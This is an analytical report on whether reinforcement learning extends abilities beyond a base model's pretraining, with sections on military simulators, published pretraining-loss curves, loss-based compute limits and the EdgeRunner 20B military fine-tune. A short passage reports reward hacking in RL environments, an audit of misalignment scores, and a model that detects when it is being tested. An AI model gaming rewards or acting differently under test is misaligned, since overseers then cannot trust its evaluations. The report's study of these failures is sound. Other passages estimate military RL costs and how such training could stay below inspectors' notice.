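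Sun and colleagues avoided that obstacle by rewriting *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots, as a programming language that no model had seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems, even with 128 tries at each. Standard RL on those puzzles did not improve its results.

The team then gave partial credit, rewarding a program for each test it passed. The model began to score above zero, but its progress soon stalled, with almost no fully correct programs. The team then switched back to the strict pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 training steps before rising sharply, and the finished model solved the whole family of problems.

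It is hard to call that elicitation. But in the team's wider tests, trained models mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution, although they could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills they had practised separately.

### When each result holds

In the most useful work of the past year, researchers train models from scratch so that they know exactly what the base model has seen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports experiments on models of 100 million parameters, pretrained on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, whatever data it used, although it improved pass@1. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just past the pretraining range, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42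 points. The gains vanished when the RL problems were much too hard.

Differences in pretraining coverage explain most of the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that reinforcement learning added no new abilities. ProRL's clearest gains came on unusual puzzles that pretraining had barely covered.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied how much of the pretraining data came from an unfamiliar setting, such as problems about schools when most were about zoos. RL could extend the skill to the new setting when 1% of the data came from it, even though those examples were all very simple, but could not when the share was zero or 0.1%.

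Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates two things a base model may lack: the individual steps of a solution and the ability to chain them. Qu taught three small models one or both of two operations on strings of digits, and showed some of the models worked examples that combined the operations. All three models then got the same RL on problems that required two to four operations in a row. The table gives pass@1 before and after RL.

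| What the model had learned before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

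RL worked only where the model had some chance of producing a complete solution; being able to do each step was not enough. A few hundred examples could create that chance. Gemma's jump from zero is consistent with this, because according to the training logs it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once before RL began.

Long tasks blur the distinction between eliciting an ability and adding one. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each right 60% of the time, independently. It completes the task about once in 27,000 tries, so it would almost certainly fail all of 256 attempts. If RL on shorter tasks makes each step 95% reliable, the model completes the whole task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no practical test would have shown it completing the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL produces new abilities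 in roughly this way, by making simple steps reliable enough for longer chains of reasoning to succeed.

Developers can also prepare a model for RL through mid-training, a stage of extra training on mathematics, code and reasoning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the same RL recipe worked well on Qwen and failed entirely on Llama because Qwen had gone through this stage. Mid-training typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a fiftieth of a 10^25 FLOP limit, so someone could add mid-training to an open-weight model that lacked it without coming near the limit.

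In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems at the limit of a model's ability, had a stronger model write solutions to only 20 of them, fine-tuned the original model on those solutions, and then ran ordinary RL. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, whereas ordinary RL alone lowered it by half a point.

All of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones on well-defined problems. Frontier labs run RL on a much larger scale, often on tasks where the model acts over many turns. Yue and colleagues suggested that this might get past the limit they found. The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence on that question.

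### A limit well above what the base displays

If RL never adds a solution that the base model could not have produced, as the strictest version of the elicitation view holds, then the base model does limit its derivatives, but that limit is far above what they now achieve. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six RL algorithms, and each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Under a treaty that froze pretraining, anyone with the weights could still try to narrow that gap with better RL.

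Whether the cap claim holds depends on what it means to say a base model "could" do something. The claim holds up fairly well for ordinary RL on familiar kinds of problem if "could" means succeeding once in a few hundred tries, but RL routinely breaks it if "could" means succeeding when it matters. Armies usually care about the second meaning. A hacker can run a failed exploit again, but a drone pilot or an air-defence crew often gets one attempt and has no use for a system that works 1% of the time.

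Testing a base model in the ordinary way, by running each test once, therefore understates what others can make of it. A regulator may record a score of 1% for a model that somebody else later trains to reach 80%. Running each test several hundred times would give a better estimate but would cost several hundred times as much.

A base model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries, shows at least some of what RL could make reliable, but it does not give a safe upper bound. A score of zero does not prove that RL would fail. Qu's Gemma model failed all 150 test problems with 64 tries at each, and RL then raised its score to 48%. Sun and colleagues' model went from solving nothing in 128 tries to solving everything. To find out what RL could add, a regulator would have to run it as a determined adversary would, with partial credit and a few worked examples.

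RL most weakens the limit that pretraining places on a single task. A 4-billion-parameter model learned through RL to solve a family of puzzles it previously could not solve at all, and a contractor with a narrow military problem and a good automatic checker might achieve the same. RL has less effect on the limit relative to the leading labs, since they can run the same RL on stronger base models, and Interconnects argues that larger models gain more from post-training. However, armies own simulators and exercise records that commercial labs may never see, so they could have better training material for some military tasks, even if their models are weaker.

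The results on teaching also suggest that containment requires more than keeping a strong model's weights secret. If the strong model's solutions to 20 problems a round can move a weaker model past its limits, access to its answers may be enough. This is why Chinese military researchers' distillation of American models matters.

### Which military tasks a program can score

RL with automatic rewards needs a program that can check results, and this is possible for some military tasks. A flight simulator records who shot down whom, how much fuel remained and whether an aircraft crossed a boundary. On a cyber range (a practice network for attack and defence), a program can check whether the attacker reached a hidden file. An attack on AISI's simulated corporate network proceeds in steps, so a trainer could also reward partial progress, the method that got the failing *Manufactoria* training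 to work. A program can score a schedule for aircraft, crews or supply convoys by counting the missions covered and the rules broken.

Command judgement is different because tasks such as mission analysis have no single correct answer. Mission analysis is the stage at which a planning staff reads the orders and intelligence and states the problem to be solved. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on it, using ten invented crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. One requirement, for example, is that a plan separthe protection of civilians from preparations for regime change.

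The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, the plans included 58% of the points stated outright in a document, but only 33% of the judgements the models had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions. Human planners who graded the same answers agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

Plans can be scored to some extent, however. The language model that serves as the benchmark's judge agreed with the human planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another. Scale AI and its partner have released the scenarios, the requirements and the scoring software, so someone could use them for RL, with the scores as the reward. The trained model would learn to cover what planners put on their checklists, which would be somewhat useful to a staff officer. But the reward would not measure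 whether the plan would have worked, and ten scenarios are very few to train on.

Even when a military task can be scored, the score may reward the wrong thing. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decision-making, warns that training purely for enemy casualties or ground gained risks repeating the errors of attrition warfare.

### RL in military simulators

Published results show how much RL depends on the reward. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes RL systems trained to plan air strikes in *Command: Modern Operations*, a detailed wargame simulator. The system chooses the routes, the weapons, the timing of attacks on air defences and the use of decoys together in one decision, or calls the mission off. Each system learned from 8,000 simulated missions across five scenarios.

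Ordinary RL earned the highest reward, but 44% of its test missions broke a limit that planners treat as absolute: crewed aircraft must survive, fuel reserves must hold, and nobody may enter closed airspace. The team's method, which allows only plans that pass a separate risk model's check, kept its estimated violation rate within 5% in every scenario. It earned as much reward as the best competing method with safety limits, but less than ordinary RL.

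A smaller project at the US Army Cyber Institute had less success. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) tried to train a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village, using a gaming computer worth $4,000 to $5,000. Training had to finish within six hours because small units rarely have longer to plan. After 3.8 hours, the reward had levelled off and the squad had not killed anyone. Four variations of the training also failed to produce a successful attack.

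Corbett thinks the system settled on a mediocre routine and stopped looking for better ones. The reward scheme may explain why. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and an episode lasted up to 5,000 decisions, so a squad could collect as much as 10 points just by approaching. Destroying the enemy earned 5 points plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, and ended the episode. Corbett now plans to start training from the human leader's own plan, much as Cai and colleagues start theirs from a teacher's solutions.

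Reinforcement learning has worked better in air combat, at least in simplified form. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports that simulated aircraft with a shared team reward developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training.

None of these systems starts from a language model, so a pretraining limit would not affect them, and they provide little evidence of how much RL would add to such a model. COA-GPT, a military planning system, does use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It drafts courses of action and revises them in response to a human planner's comments.

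## From GPT-4o to o3: large gains at nearly unchanged pretraining loss

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their frontier base models over several years. Comparing these losses with the abilities of the finished models helps show how much post-training has added. If a finished model is much better than its predecessor but its base model's loss is nearly the same, better pretraining can't explain much of the improvement.

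Loss is an average over the tokens of a text that the model has not seen before:

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum, over all *N* tokens, of ln *p*(token)

Here *p*(token) is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model assigns "really" a probability of 10% after "I", then "like" 40% and "chocolate" 25%, the negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.54. A model that assigned a probability of 100% to every correct next token would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

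### Two companies publish their figures

On 22 November 2026, alongside his proposal for common limits, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, acknowledging that they would show competitors where OpenAI stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. By Raschka's formula, these models typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40%, and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

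Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of the numbers. It puts Claude 1's loss at 0.313 in March 2023 and says an unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November 2026.

Those numbers can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's, though they look far better, because each company measured loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Companies also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one company's software cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,200, the losses are 0.90 and 0.75. The Japanese site oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) that readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves.

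The token problem can arise even within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. That concern matters less for comparisons between GPT-4o and later models.

### Same loss, very different models

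To measure the finished models, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which testing agencies also use for school examinations. In its simplest form, the method assigns every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and predicts that

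expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (capability − difficulty)))

where *s* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results. Two models can therefore receive comparable scores even if they never took the same tests, provided other models link those tests together.

Anthropic adds internal benchmarks, so its scores differ from the public ones. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's version and 164 on Epoch AI's. All scores in this table are on Anthropic's version, as 机器之心 reports them.

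| Model | Code used to measure loss | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI's | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI's | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic's | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's | 0.279 | 140.5 |
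| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's | 0.237 | 179.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Frontier scores on the public index have been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so if a point is worth roughly the same on both versions of the index, OpenAI got about 16 months of ordinary progress with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. A rule that banned models with losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

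Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale RL, but reasoning models also gain from writing much more before they answer, and the index doesn't adjust for the number of tokens used. Epoch AI found that training and longer reasoning contributed equally to the gains in one model family. If the same were true of o3, roughly 11 of the 22 points would depend on extra inference at every use. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models as the public gets them. This difference could affect comparisons between Claude and OpenAI models, but not the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

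Even an 11-point gain casts doubt on the absolute version of the cap claim. If a treaty had frozen pretraining when GPT-4o came out, developers could still have built something close to o3. They would have needed RL methods that nobody had yet scaled up, and an inspector could not have predicted those methods from any measurement of GPT-4o's loss.

The relative claim, that a weaker base model leaves a military behind its rivals, holds up better. o3 beat GPT-4.5, which had a stronger base model, because OpenAI had not given GPT-4.5 the same RL. Once developers applied heavy RL to better base models, those models moved ahead of o3. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower pretraining loss than o3 and scores 27 points higher. A military that had RL while its rivals did not could overtake them from a weaker base model, but only if they were slow to adopt RL.

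### Why loss still matters

Over longer periods, lower loss does go with greater capability. At both companies, the strongest models have the lowest losses. Anthropic's unreleased November model, with a loss of 0.225, scored 186.3, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2. Raschka finds it striking how well a measure of next-token prediction still matches the performance users notice. He says pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training makes it accessible, and the software around the model lets the model apply it to a task. Kaplan also calls loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

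Pachocki also gives practical reasons for a limit. Pretraining loss is a single number that reflects a wide range of abilities, and it doesn't reach a maximum as benchmark scores do. Developers can also measure it before starting RL, so a sharp fall might be an early sign of abilities that tests haven't yet detected.

Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Other reasonable fits give a rate four to ten times faster. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because its loss had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat.

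The kink in the curve may have explanations other than a breakthrough. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Catching up this way would produce the same kink. Ord suspects that the shape may be partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small.

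The capability indexes do not show the same kink. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's sped up in early 2026. Both had accelerated earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL, though o1 did not appear until that September. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in that period. Thezvi notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

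In an informal note, three METR researchers offer a hypothesis that could explain this. Models may differ both in the quality of their base and in how well they use additional output tokens, and the balance between the two may have changed over time in OpenAI's models. If so, the progress of 2024 and 2025 came mainly from using more tokens well, and the later improvement in the base models did not show up in the index because better token use was already raising it quickly.

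### Half the progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability rises when loss stays the same. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on the same recent texts, correcting for tokenizer differences so that the losses are comparable across companies. The reasoning models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's score on the public index from its release date and its base model's loss.

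At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at constant loss was about 52% of that. The result was much the same for loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other material, which weakens one of Ord's objections, that OpenAI's curve may reflect a growing emphasis on code.

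Militaries can download and retrain these models, so this result is more relevant than any from the closed labs. Suppose chip controls keep one country's base models at today's loss while open-weight models elsewhere continue to improve at the recent rate. After three years, that country's finished models would have gained about 21 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The others would have gained about 40, widening the gap by about 19. The controls would therefore have limited the country's capabilities relative to others, but not in absolute terms.

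If the same freeze applied to everyone, the gap would not grow. Ivanov calculates that a universal limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and might slow it less if developers moved their spending to post-training. He is unsure whether his result holds for closed models or under such a limit. The three-year projection also extends a trend from only 18 months of data. Gains at fixed loss may partly depend on progress elsewhere, because developers often use stronger models to train weaker ones, and a universal freeze would leave them without better models to train from.

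Kaplan expects labs under a loss limit to move to post-training, applying far more RL to smaller, cheaper base models, and he considers this dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and an error in one environment's reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers intended. In an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, had a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, had 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was being tested.

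Under that prediction, labs that could not improve their base models would put their best people and much of their computing power into getting more out of the existing ones. This matters for military use because any method they published or lost to thieves would work on the base models that armies already hold. Larsen and colleagues add that pretraining research would continue, leaving developers with a stock of better methods they were not yet using. A thief who ignored the limit could use those methods to train a stronger base model immediately. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

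A loss limit would also be easy to cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to some of the tokens in that text. Auditors would notice that, but Kaplan describes subtler ways to raise the loss, such as changing the final stage of training or mixing in a different training objective. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a company could make the loss look worse without hurting sales. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

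### What the same gains would cost an army

The final RL run can be cheap. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new RL methods, the developer could get an equally good model for $20 million in pretraining and the same $2 million in post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark, but OpenAI seems to have used this approach, since GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many useful tasks.

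An army that downloads its starting model would not pay for pretraining. If the $2 million figure is roughly right, most defence ministries could afford the RL run.

The compute needed for further gains rises steeply after that. In charts OpenAI published when it launched o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the model's accuracy on AIME mathematics problems from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL compute therefore has to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude to produce the same improvement. One likely reason is that a model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas in RL it may learn only whether a long attempt succeeded.

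Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Matching one such step would take roughly 700 times as much inference compute or 500,000 times as much RL compute. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the early stages of post-training, finding that tripling compute there was worth at least as much as tripling pretraining. Under the conversion from OpenAI's charts, tripling RL compute would be worth only about 1.5 times the pretraining. The charts cover a single mathematics test, so neither figure deserves much weight for military work, but both suggest that RL yields the most per unit of compute in its early stages.

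Labs could afford to keep increasing RL because they started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. xAI's launch material for Grok 4 suggested that the company's RL compute had reached the level of its pretraining compute by July 2025.

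An army that starts with a free model skips pretraining, so RL accounts for nearly all the compute it needs, and every tenfold increase in RL makes the whole project about ten times as large. If the model took 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, RL at 1% of that amount is 10^23 FLOP, or about five weeks on 100 A100 chips at full speed. RL at 10% would need 1,000 chips for the same five weeks. At 100%, RL would take as much compute as pretraining did and need 10,000 chips, so inspectors looking for big clusters would have a fair chance of finding it.

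The army could also skip some of that RL training and pay for more inference instead. According to OpenAI's curves, ten times as much RL improves performance as much as using about three times as many tokens per answer, so the extra training saves money overall only if the army uses the model heavily.

Compute for the final run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's total spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went on experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it lacked time, experiments and good post-training data. An army can avoid many failed experiments by copying published recipes, but it would still have to build the practice tasks. A 22-point rise on an index that covers many fields probably takes a great many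 of them. A contractor who wants one skill, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of network equipment, needs far fewer. Here too, RL can overcome a limit on pretraining most cheaply when the goal is a single task.

The open-weight models in Ivanov's sample had all gone through reasoning training before release, so the models an army would download already include much of the improvement that takes little compute. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months by one estimate, and Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that this pace could continue for not much more than a year. After that, developers would need larger training budgets overall.

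### One lab's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.

The delay is a weak test of a general limit. Anthropic's competitors could keep training, so one of them might reach a dangerous capability first whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic could keep improving its methods and use the better ones in the postponed run, which matters a good deal if Kaplan is right that algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress. It could also continue post-training the unreleased November model it already had. A military that works from downloaded models would have noticed no difference, because its starting model did not depend on Anthropic's next run.

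A limit on every developer would remove only the first of those escapes. If Ivanov's result applied to the closed labs, freezing everyone's pretraining loss for six weeks would set them back by up to about 20 days of progress on the index. They might recover much of that when the freeze ended, since they would have six weeks of unused pretraining research ready to apply.

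## EdgeRunner 20B: a small open model fine-tuned for US military tasks

Many military users want a language model mainly for its knowledge of what the manuals prescribe, what the acronyms stand for, and which form goes with which piece of equipment. Fine-tuning can add such facts to a model with little compute, and the US Army has been trying this on open models since 2023.

### The Army's first fine-tunes

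The early models are now several generations old and matter mainly as history. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three of them from The Research and Analysis Center (TRAC), part of Army Futures Command. In late 2022, TRAC's analysts had used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarise and sort documents during a large Army experiment. T0 often did well, but it did poorly on text full of Army jargon and equipment descriptions. The analysts could not switch to a commercial service because the experiment ran on classified networks.

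So they downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens of text, and trained their own models on them. For the third, TRACLM-v3, they used Mixtral, a larger open model, to turn the publications into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, and added 300,000 general ones. Training Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model on this mixture took 26 hours on four A100 chips, which is at most 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

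On 577 multiple-choice questions from Army courses, TRACLM-v3 scored 69.9%, compared with 60.8% for Mistral's own chat version of the same base model. But Llama 3, a newer general model with 8 billion parameters and no Army tuning, scored 72.9%. On that test, waiting for a newer free model would have helped the Army more than its own training did. TRACLM-v3 led Llama 3 by about 7 points when averaged over all five of TRAC's Army tests, though the other four were language exercises on military text, such as filling in a missing word.

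### Turning documents into training data

In October 2025, EdgeRunner AI, a start-up founded by veterans, used much the same method with a better starting model and twice as many examples. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models. OpenAI had already post-trained it, so EdgeRunner started with a finished reasoning model.

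The company wanted a model that works without a connection. An enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the link to it, and security rules keep classified data off public networks. The team measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 262 on a high-end gaming graphics card, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. A local model also has no fee per query. The team estimated that GPT-5 would cost about $250 a year for someone asking 25 questions each working day, but more than $14,000 for a system that checked an incoming feed every minute.

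The training data came from military documents and websites. Software extracted the text and split it into chunks, and three language models then worked on it in turn:

1. The first model summarised each document.
2. The second read each chunk together with the summary of the whole document, and wrote several questions and answers about it. The summary helped because a chunk on its own often lacks context.
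3. The third judged every pair. It passed the good ones, rewrote those with small faults such as bad formatting, and rejected the rest.

This left 1.6 million records. The team refined the prompts for each stage by training models on the output and seeing how well those models did.

### An upper bound on the training compute

FitzGerald and colleagues do not give a figure for compute, but they give enough detail to bound it with the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, the model has 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. The final run went through the 1.6 million records ten times, with sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. If every record had filled a whole sequence, the run would have processed 1.6 million × 4,096 × 10, or about 6.6 × 10^10 tokens, and used 6 × (3.6 × 10^9) × (6.6 × 10^10), or about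 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

The true figure is probably far lower. A sequence of 4,096 tokens holds about 3,000 words, much more than a typical question and answer, and the team packed several records into each sequence. If the average record had 400 tokens, the run took about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, close to the TRAC figure. This calculation leaves out the unsuccessful runs and the compute used to write and judge the training data. The team did more than 40 full runs, most with a single pass through the data. Even fifty runs at the upper bound would total about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, under 1% of a 10^25 limit.

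The final run alone would have used at most 1/7,000 of that limit. Eight A100 chips could do it in a week at full speed, so no inspector looking for large clusters would notice. Most of the ten passes may also have been unnecessary, since a run with one pass and slightly different settings made only 1.6% more errors on the largest test, a difference within the margin of error.

### The comparison with GPT-5

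The team built four test sets of questions with answers based on official sources. Three came from the pipeline that had produced the training data, adapted with different prompts. They cover combat arms (180 questions, mostly on infantry), combat medicine (446) and general military knowledge (5,000, mil-bench-5k). Three US Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience vetted them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set, 142 questions on cyber operations, from scratch and without AI.

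A separate model called Selene, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect. The team ran the smaller test sets two or three times to reduce noise.

GPT-5 and EdgeRunner 20B can both reason for a shorter or longer time before answering, so the team compared them at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The team published relative error rates but withheld the actual scores. In the table, 100 is GPT-5's error rate on that test at medium reasoning, and lower is better. Each cell lists GPT-5 first and EdgeRunner 20B second, along with the result for EdgeRunner.

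| Test set | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 101 vs 96, tie | 100 vs 73, tie | 110 vs 72, win |
| Combat medic | 133 vs 122, tie | 100 vs 132, tie | 90 vs 152, loss |
| Cyber | 165 vs 204, tie | 100 vs 139, tie | 157 vs 143, tie |
| Mil-bench-5k | 104 vs 110, loss | 100 vs 95, win | 99 vs 94, win |

That makes three wins, two losses and seven ties. EdgeRunner AI's press release, *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT-5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks*, also refers to "GPT-5 class AI capabilities" on a soldier's own device. The research paper makes more modest claims and acknowledges that small models may well be worse overall.

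### What a tie means

FitzGerald and colleagues count a result as a win or a loss if two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time, and as a tie otherwise. A tie therefore means that the test didn't detect a difference, and a small enough test will miss almost any difference. To show that two models are equal, a tester has to decide beforehand what size of gap is too small to matter, then show that the real gap is smaller than that.

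The cyber test set is too imprecise to show whether EdgeRunner matches GPT-5. At medium reasoning, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 points. Its true error rate could plausibly be from a third of GPT-5's to two and a half times as high, even ignoring the uncertainty in GPT-5's own score. Yet the paper's abstract says that, apart from the two losses, EdgeRunner "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 with at least 95% statistical significance. That claim wrongly treats seven comparisons that found no significant difference as evidence that the models perform equally well.

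The wins also need some caution, because one of twelve comparisons could easily look significant by chance. A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by twelve, to about 0.4%. Both losses pass that threshold, but of the three wins, only the one on mil-bench-5k at medium reasoning does. The other win on that set narrowly misses it.

The error bars also reveal something about the hidden scores. If each answer earns between 0 and 1 mark, the average error *e* over *n* questions has a standard error of at most √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). Let *r* be the standard error as a fraction of *e*. Rearranging gives

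*e* ≤ 1 / (1 + *n* × *r*²)

On the cyber set, *r* for GPT-5 at medium reasoning is about 0.41. Assuming the published bars are ordinary standard errors, GPT-5 lost at most 4% of the marks, equivalent to fewer than six questions. EdgeRunner made 39% more errors, equivalent to about two more questions. On the medic set, GPT-5 lost at most 5.5% of the marks. These two tests were too easy to distinguish well between two good models, although EdgeRunner did clearly worse on the medic set at high reasoning, where it made about 70% more errors than GPT-5.

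Mil-bench-5k is much more informative. It has 5,000 questions, and GPT-5's error rate may have been as high as 40%. The two models' error rates were within 6% of each other at every reasoning setting, so the claim that they are nearly equal holds up here. The wins are small, though, since 5% fewer errors is a gain of at most two percentage points.

### Who wrote the test, and who had the book

All three wins came on test sets from EdgeRunner's own pipeline. The team removed training records that matched test questions exactly or closely, but both checks could miss a record that covered the same passage in different words. That overlap is fair to some extent, since the aim was to teach the model what the documents contain.

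The tests may also have favored EdgeRunner 20B's style of answer, and this problem is harder to dismiss. The model had learned from 1.6 million answers written by this kind of pipeline, and the grader compared its answers with reference answers of the same origin. One sample question asks how "systemic disruption" helps defeat an enemy in a city, and the reference answer lists three particular mechanisms. A sensible answer with a different list might lose marks. The officers checked that the reference answers were accurate, but other answers could also be good. FitzGerald and colleagues also don't report checking the grader against human graders on these tests, though such a check was reported for the mission-analysis benchmark MA-Bench.

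The cyber set avoids the problem of shared origin, and EdgeRunner won none of the three comparisons on that set. With so few questions and errors, this result is weak evidence either way.

The team also seems to have compared training settings on these same four test sets. If those scores guided the choice of the final model, its results are somewhat inflated, as the best score from many attempts usually is. Outsiders can't easily check this because the test sets are secret for national security reasons. Only US military members and civil servants may ask to audit them.

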